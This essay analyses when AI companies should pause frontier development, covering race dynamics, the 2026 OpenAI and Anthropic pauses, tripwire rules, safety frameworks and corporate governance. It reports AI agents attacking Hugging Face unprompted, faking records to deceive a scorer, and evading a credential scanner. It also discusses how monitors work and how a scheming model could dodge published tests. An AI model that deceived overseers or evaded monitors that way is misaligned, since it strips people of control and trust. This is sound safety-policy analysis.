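If one American company pauses alone, another American company is most likely to take the lead, because a Chinese developer would first have to overtake every American company that kept going. The seven-month gap with China therefore mainly limits how long all the leading American companies can pause together. Amodei describes this case in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, saying that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

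The distinction matters because rivals with a higher q tend to have a lower h. Other American companies could take the lead within weeks, but replacing one American leader with another may add little danger. The rivals that Americans fear most are further behind.

Suppose a company stops for three months, with an 80 percent chance that another American company takes the lead, which would add 3 percentage points of risk, and a 5 percent chance that a Chinese company does, which would add 20. The added risk from rivals is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.034, still less than the 0.06 in the earlier example. Now suppose that all the American companies stop for nine months and the chance of a Chinese lead rises to 60 percent. That alone adds 0.12, so the pause would have to remove at least 80 percent of the risk from the suspect model. It might, since nine months is long enough to test a repair properly.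 In AI 2027, the committee fears a Chinese rival only two months behind, which leaves far less time.

A pause can also slow some rivals, as Kokotajlo argues. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that on September 8 the FBI and two other American agencies said Chinese developers had been extracting capabilities from advanced American models by distillation. Those developers would have less to learn from if American companies held back new releases, but pausing only internal work would affect them much less.

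Even with good measurements, people would have to decide how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI policy at GovAI, asked people in Washington and got no clear answer beyond an implied "the larger, the better." Qian notes that evaluations over the past year have consistently shown Chinese models behind, yet many people still say China is catching up, partly because they count advantages that matter little to frontier models. Qian thinks the fear of losing could become a permanent reason to put off any slowdown. A company could guard against this by writing down how likely it thinks a rival is to overtake it during a pause of one, three or six months, and revising those estimates as new models appear.

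### When AI does the research

Automated AI research could make a company lose more of its lead with each month it pauses. At the recent pace, a company that pauses for a month loses a little over one point of its lead on Epoch AI's index, and a rival 8 points behind needs about seven months to catch up. If AI systems made research five times as fast for everyone, the company would lose nearly six points a month, and the rival would catch up in about six weeks.

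A company that pauses might not catch up when it resumes. While it isn't using its best model for research, it has to rely on people and weaker models. A rival that moves ahead during the pause can use its new model to speed up work on the next one, so the paused company may restart at a slower pace than the rival and keep falling further behind.

Some of this effect also helps the company that pauses, because AI systems it still trusts could speed up safety research, and each week of the pause would then remove a larger share of the risk. Experiments also need chips, and faster researchers can't produce more of those immediately. The fivefold speed-up is only an assumption. Scores on the index have risen in roughly a straight line since September 2024, with no sign of a runaway increase. However, a point on the index may not represent a fixed amount of research.

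If research is about to speed up, a company has some reason to pause early, when a month's delay would lose less progress. But it would be studying weaker models and might miss faults that appear in stronger ones.

### What rivals did during the 2026 pauses

OpenAI's pause of some RL training in August is limited evidence of how rivals behave when a leading company slows down. Anthropic, one of its closest rivals, had also paused some of its training.

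Chinese companies continued to release models but seem to have lost ground to American companies over the summer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, which is better at coding and at carrying out long tasks alone. Kimi K3, from the Beijing startup Moonshot AI, ranked third in the world in July on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. By mid-September it had dropped to ninth, and The Korea Times lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI among the companies whose new models had passed it. OpenAI evidently released a stronger model despite its pause.

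The gap was still large in late November, when Tom's Hardware reported scores on the same index of 65 for Anthropic's best public model and 47 for the best Chinese model. A recent change in Artificial Analysis's method had slightly lowered the Chinese models' standing, and the new limits on chips may explain some of the remaining gap.

These events are weak evidence about the effects of a pause. Companies plan training and releases months ahead, so a model that appeared in August mostly reflects decisions made before the pause. Anthropic also had its own reason to stop, because its models had broken into other companies' systems. Nolan reports that some people in the industry credited the employees' "Pacing the Frontier" letter with the pauses at both companies. If the letter or the same run of accidents led both companies to pause, Anthropic's pause doesn't show that one company's restraint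 encourages another's.

The pause was also too small to be a good test of whether rivals would catch up. It lasted two weeks, while a model typically leads for seven. It stopped only some training, and OpenAI's researchers had already moved much of their computing power from Astra to other models. A rival changing its training schedule after hearing about a pause would be better evidence, but outsiders rarely see those schedules.

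A pause may even help a company keep its lead if its staff want it to pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that OpenAI would lose more researchers without a pause. Axios noted that OpenAI's head of safety systems and several other senior people concerned with safety had recently left. Losing them might not slow the development of new models much, but it would make it harder for OpenAI to learn anything useful during a pause.

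### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Simulated races can run to the end, which the 2026 pauses could not. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop game about the race to advanced AI, players usually form four teams, two as the American and Chinese governments and two as technology companies. Each turn, the teams choose policies and research projects, some in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens, often by rolling dice. A team that builds the game's most advanced kind of AI has to roll dice to find out whether it is safe.

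*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on three facilitators' memories of 43 games they ran between September 2020 and July 2024. The facilitators also helped design the game and wrote the paper, and they filled in a standard record for only 17 of the games. Their account is best read as the impressions of experienced observers.

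In almost every game, the facilitator offered the team that was about to deploy the most advanced AI a chance to delay. No team delayed because of safety concerns. The players knew about the danger, since in at least 25 games more than half of them worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, then cut corners near the end. But players lose nothing real if the imaginary world ends, and reaching advanced AI helps them win, so they may take more risks than a real executive would.

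Leads were often short-lived. More than one team often reached the most advanced AI on the last turn, and stealing models or research secrets was among the most common moves. A company with poor security could therefore lose its lead even if it never paused.

In quite a few games, the country or group in second place attacked the leader to stop it from finishing, sometimes because it saw the leader's AI as a threat to its survival. The simple risk comparison counts only the danger of losing the lead, so it would need another term for the risk of being attacked while ahead.

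The games give little support to the assumption that a Chinese lead would be much less safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that players portrayed the Chinese government as at least as careful about AI safety as the American one. But most players came from the United States and Europe, and many were less comfortable playing Chinese teams than Western ones, so their portrayal is weak evidence about the real government.

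Pausing before anyone reached the most advanced AI often led to a better ending, because players had time to check that their systems were safe. The facilitators admit that such caution is perhaps less realistic, and they also decided how much the safety work counted. Players sometimes paused while the most advanced AI was still some way off, but they never paused for safety once it was within reach. This is a bad sign for Greenblatt and Larsen's Plan C, which relies on a company to save most of its lead for a late pause and then take that pause.

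## Rules fixed in advance or a vote on the day

A company that expects its managers to keep racing near the finish, as the players of Intelligence Rising do, could set a tripwire. A tripwire is a condition, written down in advance, that obliges the developer to stop as soon as it is met. The alternative is a discretionary decision, in which named people decide what to do when the evidence arrives, as the committee in AI 2027 does.

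Supporters of tripwires think people judge better before they are under pressure. A year before the decision, nobody has customers waiting for the suspect model or a career built on it, and nobody knows how close the nearest rival will be. An early rule also gives staff time to build the tools for a shutdown, and outsiders can check later whether the company followed it.

### Why a promise to stop may not hold

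A promise can fail even if nobody panics or changes their values. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described the problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A plan is time-inconsistent if it is best at the start but stops being best once people have acted on it. In one of their examples, a government that wants to keep houses off a flood plain announces that it will never build dams there. If people build houses anyway, protecting them becomes the best policy. People who foresee this ignore the announcement and build, and the government ends up paying for dams it never wanted.

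Similarly, most of the benefits of a promise to pause come early. The promise attracts careful researchers, reassures regulators and may persuade rivals to promise the same. By the time the evidence arrives, the company has already had much of that benefit, while all the losses from stopping are still ahead.

Suppose a company promises to pause if it finds signs of misalignment, which has a 20 percent chance of happening. The promise is worth 5 units to the company if people believe it. Pausing would lose the company 10 units and spare it 8 in expected harm. (The harm to everyone else may be far larger, but the company doesn't bear it.) If the promise is believed and kept, its expected value to the company is 5 − 0.2 × (10 − 8) = 4.6. But once the company finds signs of misalignment, continuing is better for it by 2, so it continues. Anyone who can predict this won't believe the promise,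 and the company never gets the 5. The company would therefore benefit from facing a penalty of more than 2 for breaking the promise, because that would make the promise believable.

AI companies face small legal penalties for breaking their safety promises. Many have put these promises in a frontier safety framework, a published policy that links dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework, though what counts as a violation is legally unclear. By comparison, investors valued Anthropic at around $1.3 trillion in late November, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Angry employees and a damaged reputation probably deter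 a company more than the fine does.

A company can also avoid breaking a rule by changing it first. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the board approves changes after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Anthropic must publish the new version no later than the day it takes effect. In principle, a company with such a clause could find evidence of misalignment and weaken its rule the same day. A 90-day wait before any change took effect would make this much harder.

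### Signals that nobody can write down

Whoever writes a tripwire has to choose its signal before seeing the model it is meant for, and often chooses badly. Anthropic's first policy made the ability to replicate autonomously a trigger for stricter safeguards. Those safeguards would have been expensive, and a year later Anthropic decided that this ability, at the level it had picked, didn't require them. It turned the trigger into a "checkpoint" for further testing.

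Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has caused more trouble. One way to cross it is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because AI systems are doing the research. But AI could greatly speed up research while something else, such as a chip shortage, slows it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. In July 2026 Anthropic decided that this case would not count as crossing the threshold, and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The change may be a sensible correction, but it also makes the threshold harder to reach. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has changed a rule because it learned something or because it wanted to avoid being bound by the rule.

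A company could try to avoid false alarms by requiring several tests to agree. Suppose it has three independent tests for misalignment, each of which catches half of misaligned models and wrongly flags 1 percent of sound ones. The company runs them on 1,000 sound versions of its models in a year.

| Rule | False stops in a year | Misaligned models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if any test is positive | About 30 | 87.5% |
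| Stop if two are positive | About 0.3 | 50% |
| Stop if all three are positive | About 0.001 | 12.5% |

The first rule would stop work on a false alarm every couple of weeks, and the last would miss seven misaligned models in eight. The middle rule looks reasonable given the example's error rates, but no company knows these rates for its own tests. If the tests share software, or the model recognises all of them as tests, the middle rule could miss nearly every misaligned model.

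The best argument for discretion is that people deciding on the day can ask whether the tests share software, weigh a strange result that no rule covers, and choose a response that fits the danger. But discretion also lets them explain a warning away. OpenAI's on-call staff were completely free to stop the hacking test when the June alert came in, and they advised that it could continue.

### What the companies promised

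In 2023 Anthropic sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels. According to GovAI's summary of the policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic revised the policy in October 2024, it said it was keeping its commitment "not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

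Other companies made a similar promise at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers each agreed to set and publish their own thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has the bluntest wording. It defines a Critical level of capability in biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. If a model reaches that level in any of these areas before OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, the company is to "halt further development".

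A separate clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has developed or released a model at one of the framework's danger levels without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's. These conditions limit a race to the bottom but don't prevent one, because two companies could each respond to the other's latest reduction in safeguards with a smaller reduction of their own.

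Anthropic's version 3.0, in February 2026, replaced its pledge with recommendations for the whole industry, which the company says it can't commit to following alone. Two scenarios still oblige it to delay. Both concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
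- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

Neither condition is likely to hold often. The top model typically keeps first place for about seven weeks, and companies know little about each other's unreleased work, so clear evidence of a safe lead would be rare. An April revision added that Anthropic may pause in other cases, and the current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so, which leaves the decision to the company's discretion.

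Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast". (Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens.) Karnofsky replied that the policy had never been as binding as it looked, because Anthropic could always revise it and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

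This is a fair answer to the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but a weaker defence of the old policy, because a rule that a company may drop when its rivals don't follow it gives little protection in a race. Critics also object to the new policy. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reproduces a list of complaints in which the policy advocate Nathan Calvin wrote that version 3 "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop" when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risk. He also complained that a document Anthropic wrote to supplement the policy has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

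Whether this was time inconsistency depends on what Anthropic learned between 2023 and 2026. It could hardly have known in 2023 how ambiguous its biology tests would be. But it was obvious from the beginning that rivals might refuse to stop, and this is the main reason Anthropic gives for withdrawing its promise. If a company foresees a difficulty, makes the promise anyway and withdraws it when the difficulty arrives, its behavior looks a lot like Kydland and Prescott's flood plain example.

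### How much the frameworks commit anyone to

Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 companies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Their benchmark includes a commitment to pause development or deployment if a company can't achieve the controls that its own thresholds call for. Most companies instead write about pausing with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and it is often unclear who makes the final decision.

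Overall scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere, a Canadian developer, to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent, so companies could fix much of the weakness by copying practices already in use. The scores measure what companies have written down, and a company may be more or less careful than its documents suggest. Anthropic's score also dates from two months before it dropped the pledge.

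Companies have proposed more rules since October 2026, though few of them would force anyone to stop. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date. The Swedish site Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company activated part of its existing policy in November, but does not specify which part. The 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors is a rule fixed in advance. Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible is different, because it depends on what the company believes at the time.

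OpenAI published an essay on November 30, the same day as Amodei's, proposing that developers show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each in a series of capability thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). OpenAI would base the thresholds largely on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the test for passing the first would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. That would tie a capability threshold to something that matters for misalignment, but OpenAI proposed it as a shared industry standard, and it doesn't yet bind anyone.

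### Rules about what a model can do

Most tripwires measure capability, and very few measure misalignment. All three of OpenAI's Critical levels describe things a model could do. Sandbagging and undermining safeguards appear in OpenAI's framework only as "research categories". If OpenAI finds that a model tends to undermine safeguards and also has High or Critical capabilities, it must make sure its case for the safeguards still holds, but it doesn't have to stop.

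OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (PF) requires safeguards against misalignment before a model with High hacking ability is used internally at large scale. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that hacking is the only category that triggers this requirement, and that OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that the safeguards work, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

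Google DeepMind has come closer to setting a threshold for misalignment. In February 2025 it added levels of "instrumental reasoning" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches them when it understands its situation well enough, and can act stealthily enough, that the company can't rule out its undermining human control. The levels still measure ability, so a loyal model could reach them and a scheming model with weaker abilities could stay below them.

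Anthropic's category "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" covers models that have wide access and some capacity for subterfuge, and that people rely on heavily. The company promises to describe this danger from its own models in its risk reports. Some of the evidence in its August *Risk Report* (2026) makes severe hidden misalignment only "somewhat unlikely", and managers still have to decide what probability is low enough.

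A pause rule based on capability is easier to apply than one based on misalignment. Staff can train a model to do its best on a test and treat the result as a minimum, but they have no comparable way to bring out a hidden goal. A capability rule also applies to a model that conceals its misalignment perfectly. But if a company finds clear signs of misalignment in a model below every capability threshold, its framework gives the safety team no rule to cite in support of a pause.

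### Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's instruction to halt. A model reaches the Critical level for hacking if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal.

Some experts thought OpenAI had passed this point before anyone discussed Astra. Nolan's *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models* (2026) reported on July 25 that the models behind the Hugging Face attack may have belonged in the category that required a temporary pause. OpenAI evidently disagreed, since it later called Astra its first Critical model. The experts' reading is plausible, because the agents had attacked a real company without being told to. The threshold is therefore unclear, since it allows both readings even after an actual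 break-in.

According to Axios, OpenAI said on August 7 that it "cannot rule out" Critical ability in Astra, and the framework then required it to slow down until the right safeguards were in place. But the company paused only the Astra work that fell short of its stricter security rules, and it gave safety and alignment work priority in the move to more secure systems.

On a strict reading, "halt further development" means all development. OpenAI could reply that the halt lasts only until it has specified adequate safeguards, so work that met its new rules could resume. It could add that it had not yet established that Astra was Critical. The wording supports this defence, which is a problem because OpenAI wrote the standard after it had the model and then decided for itself which work met it.

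OpenAI said in its 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the Astra finding, it planned to make the update but had not yet done so. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reported that by then the framework, most of which dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems the company was building.

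On September 1 OpenAI classed Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model with limits on its hacking abilities. The framework allows the release of a Critical model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so this didn't break the rule. OpenAI's leaders make that judgement on the advice of an internal safety group.

The rule required OpenAI to do something about Astra but let it choose what. It probably had a real effect, since computing for Astra-class RL work fell by more than half in the following week. But OpenAI was also tightening security after the Hugging Face attack and might have restricted Astra anyway, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the rule caused. Hacking ability triggered the rule, so a model that had lied to its developers but was a mediocre hacker would not have triggered it.

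### Thirty minutes to disprove an alarm

OpenAI's 30-minute rule is much closer to a working tripwire. Simple detectors monitor the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. If the alert is serious, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can disprove the alert within another 30 minutes, so a real breach could continue for about an hour.

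The rule covers all RL training and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and any use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running a model.

The 30-minute rule reverses the burden of proof in the Critical threshold. Work stops unless staff can show that an alarm is false, whereas under the Critical threshold it continues unless somebody establishes that a model is dangerous. If the 30-minute rule had applied to the June 27 alert, staff could hardly have shown that the alarm was false, so the test would have stopped well before the attack on Hugging Face. This assumes that the monitors would have classed the activity as a critical breach, and at that time OpenAI did not monitor every run that used tools.

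False alarms do so little harm that the rule is easy to follow, but it doesn't specify when work may resume or whether ten alarms about one model should be treated as stronger evidence than ten unrelated accidents.

The rule also depends on what the monitors can detect. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real aims, a risk that OpenAI tries to reduce in training. Detectors that read internal activity also give some protection, but a model that stayed within every security boundary while giving its successor subtly bad data would not set off this kind of alarm.

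### A tripwire for misalignment

A rule for misalignment could assign the burden of proof the same way the 30-minute rule does, but for a larger stop. One version might read as follows.

1. **Trigger.** In two separate tasks, a model breaks a restriction that its reasoning or records show it had noticed, and hides this from people or from a system that checks its work.
2. **Check.** A team that doesn't develop the model reruns each task up to 300 times on isolated machines, without any instruction to succeed at all costs. If the behaviour recurs in either task, the company must stop.
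3. **Deadline.** The model does no work on its successor during the check. If the team has not cleared it within seven days, the company must stop.
4. **Stop.** The company ends RL training of the model and withdraws it from internal use, along with any version that shares the suspect training. Frozen copies stay available for study.
5. **Restart.** Work resumes only after staff have removed the likely cause and the behaviour stays away in tests that nobody working on the repair has seen.
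6. **Changes.** A change to the rule takes effect after 90 days and never applies to an open case.

The number of reruns matters because bad behaviour may be rare. If a model misbehaves in 1 percent of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is 18 percent with 20 reruns and 95 percent with 300.

OpenAI's research model would probably have triggered this rule. Its agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of bounds, and some faked records to deceive the scorer. A rule that covered only deceiving people would mostly not have applied to them. Nobody could have rerun a week-long attack by 700 agents 300 times, so the stop would have taken effect at the deadline.

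The rule would not have caught OpenAI's earlier model for long tasks when it split a login credential to get past a scanner, because the model stated openly what it was doing. OpenAI withdrew that model anyway, so a tripwire should set a minimum and leave managers free to stop sooner. More seriously, the rule would never have caught Agent-4, because the evidence against it came from noise tests and probe readings, with no visible violation. A second, weaker tripwire could help. If two methods that share no software both suggested deception, the model would be barred from building its successor for 30 days but would continue its other work. The company could tolerate a few false alarms because the restriction would be brief and limited to one role.

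The company could also evade the rule by describing incidents differently. According to Calvin, Anthropic sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, saying that its models' break-ins were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" and not as evidence of misaligned goals. The trigger therefore depends on what the model did, regardless of why. Lawyers could still spend seven days arguing over whether Mythos 5 had "noticed" the restriction, because it had concluded that it was in a simulation.

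Under a fixed rule, a company might monitor less, since each monitor it adds can only make a pause more likely. To prevent this, the rule would need to require a minimum level of monitoring. A published rule will also end up in the training data of later models, and a capable scheming model could work out exactly what to avoid. The company can publish the condition for pausing and keep the tests secret, but this makes evasion harder, not impossible.

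The rule is also likely to be triggered by mistake. The instructions for a hacking test may allow a model to break into one machine but be unclear about the next, so an honest mistake looks like a violation. Before adopting the rule, a company could apply it to its incident records from the past year. If the rule would have stopped its best model every month, the trigger needs to be narrower, because managers would soon abolish the rule. Applied to OpenAI's 2026 records, a good version would produce one stop before July and very few others.

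## Who decides inside the company, and whether a pause survives commercial pressure

Even if a tripwire is well written, someone must have the authority to declare that a model has met the condition, and to keep the work stopped as losses grow. In AI 2027, ten people share that authority and split 6–4. In real companies, it belongs mostly to a few executives. Outside directors and trustees supervise them, but their clearest powers are over releases, and those powers matter least if the suspect model is used only inside the company.

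### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI consists of a nonprofit and a business that the nonprofit controls. The business took its present form in October 2025, after the attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to object in return for a list of commitments.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is a small group of directors from the nonprofit's board. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the committee can demand safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the business's board but can't be a member. Sam Altman left the committee in 2024.

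The committee has used this power. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that it could "request delays of model releases" but would not say whether it had done so. He later testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman that it had formally requested a delay twice, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that criticises OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the testimony and notes that nobody outside the company knows when or why the committee acted.

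The committee's power over training is less clear. In the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI agrees that the committee oversees safety practices in both "model development and deployment", and promises it an "effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. Development normally includes training, so the committee could argue that it may block a training run or the internal use of a model. But the memorandum specifies only a power to halt releases. A separate contract, which OpenAI has not published, defines the approval right.

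The committee also has to learn about the evidence in time. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that they have staff of their own. It also could not establish whether anyone told the members about the agents' message board before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI says the committee is overseeing the investigation.

On safety and security questions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the company's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits everyone, and not shareholders' profits. This rule is unusually strong, and in principle it removes lost revenue from the decision. But a director may still argue that a pause would harm the mission by letting a less careful rival win, and someone worried about revenue could easily make the same argument. The nonprofit also owns a stake in the business worth nearly $200 billion, and in September Kolter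 was still the only member of the nonprofit's board who did not also sit on the business's board.

### Two people at Anthropic

Under the scaling policy Anthropic adopted in July 2026, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether development or deployment goes ahead. The responsible scaling officer is the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy. Both officials tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust after they decide.

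An exception applies when a major part of the company's case for proceeding is that its models add little to the danger other developers' models already pose. The board and the Trust must then both approve the risk report. Management needs fewer approvals if it argues that the model is safe. The rule is a sensible check on the argument from competition, but it also gives management a reason to describe the model as safe.

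The Trust can't directly order a halt to training. Its main power is to elect and remove a majority of the company's directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company files before it first sells shares to the public. If the chief executive insisted on using a suspect model, the trustees could appoint directors willing to replace him, but that might take too long in an emergency.

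After the share offering, Anthropic's founders will also jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. They may accept a large loss for safety, but they may also decide that the loss is too large, which OpenAI's directors officially can't do.

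Google DeepMind is part of Google and has no comparable trust or nonprofit above it. Under the 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council review the response plan when a model reaches a warning threshold. Google's executives and the board of its parent company, Alphabet, have the final say.

| Company | Who can delay a release | Who can stop training or internal use | Who can replace the decision-makers |
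|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Executives; the Safety and Security Committee | Executives; staff responding to a serious alert; possibly the committee | The nonprofit's board, which appoints and removes the business's directors |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and responsible scaling officer | The same two people | The board, most of whose members the Trust elects |
| Google DeepMind | Executives, advised by internal councils | The same | Google's management and Alphabet's board |

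### Five days in November 2023

The last resort in each case is to replace the people in charge. OpenAI's board tried this on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Altman and said he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The nonprofit's directors had full legal authority to do so.

Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Microsoft, the largest of them, offered jobs to him and to any employee who followed him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Many of them also expected to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days of firing Altman, OpenAI agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

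A law firm's review later found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, so the episode can't show how staff would react to a halt on safety grounds. The directors had also explained their decision badly, and a board that could show employees records of a model's misbehavior might have got far more support. But the directors could not stop employees from leaving, and without them there would have been little of the company left to govern.

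Employees of AI companies could force a pause as easily as prevent one. In 2026 many of them signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and OpenAI's researchers raised safety concerns before the company shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic is giving employees a special class of shares with votes on certain matters. Mowshowitz says these votes depend almost entirely on how many shares employees have pledged to charity. He also says founders and employees can jointly overrule the Trust. If he is right, an alliance like the one that brought Altman back could defeat the trustees by voting, without threatening to resign.

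### Who ordered the pauses of 2026

Altman and Pachocki explained OpenAI's August pause to the public, but neither Fortune nor Axios named the person or body that ordered it. Nolan attributed Anthropic's training pause only to the company. Under Anthropic's policy, the decision would normally fall to Amodei and the responsible scaling officer. At OpenAI, Altman could have decided on the pause, the internal safety group could have recommended it, or Kolter's committee could have demanded it.

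Who ordered a pause affects how secure it is. If Altman ordered it, he could end it as soon as he was satisfied or lost patience, but if the committee ordered it, he would presumably need its consent to resume. OpenAI could settle the question by publishing who approved each stop and restart.

### What a pause costs

A pause in training doesn't immediately reduce sales, because customers keep paying for existing models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and Mowshowitz reports another $16.8 billion in the third quarter, when it paused some of its training. Growth slowed from 145 percent in the second quarter to 45 percent in the third, but Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the models Anthropic had on sale and strong competition from OpenAI.

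A longer pause would be more expensive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. If Anthropic stopped releasing models for a year while its rivals continued, it would end up with no models that new to sell.

Anthropic also has to pay for chips whether or not it uses them. Yeni Şafak puts its commitments since late 2025 at $417 billion or more. One set of agreements, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December. Six weeks at that rate comes to about $4.3 billion. Anthropic could afford that even if all of those chips sat idle, since it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. In practice it would use many of them to serve customers or study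 its models, so it would waste less.

Investors' reactions could matter much more. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, a drop more than a hundred times as large as those six weeks of payments. Slower growth and falling prices probably explain most of the drop, and nothing suggests that the pauses caused it. But an executive preparing a share offering has good reason to worry more about how investors see a pause than about idle chips. Outside shareholders won't be able to outvote Anthropic's founders, but they can sell, and a falling share price also hurts employees who own shares. OpenAI has postponed its offering until 2027, which may spare it some of this pressure for now.

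Safeguards can delay work more than the pause that produced them. OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20 percent, so with a fixed number of chips, the company can do only about 83 percent as much of that work. Over a year, that is equivalent to losing two months of the work, whereas OpenAI paused some of its RL training for only two weeks. The delay is shorter if researchers have spare chips or are limited more by other things. Anthropic has also taken on a continuing burden, because in April it began moving about 150 product engineers to security work.

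### What Anthropic told investors

In its filing, Anthropic warns that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" that don't adopt similar ones. Investors who buy shares after reading this would find it hard to argue that they weren't warned of a possible safety delay.

But the filing also makes some pauses harder. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in "closing the loop", or having its models improve their own successors. If so, Anthropic has told investors that its business depends on the work a careful company would halt first if it suspected a model was misaligned. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as confirming that Anthropic will not slow down alone, beyond letting outside evaluators into the company, and he complains that the filing plays down what Anthropic would give up for safety.

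In its S-1 filing, Anthropic also warns that misaligned models in internal use could introduce weaknesses "into the training of future models" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, which may reduce its ability to measure their alignment.

Wharton School professor David Hsu told CBS News (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI while admitting that capability could outpace safety. He called this a governance issue, not an ordinary technology risk.

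### The commercial case for stopping

A company can also lose a lot of money by continuing development. Anthropic tells investors that it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause, and that the whole insurance industry might not have enough money to cover a catastrophic incident. A pause of a few weeks would cost little compared with uninsured damage on that scale.

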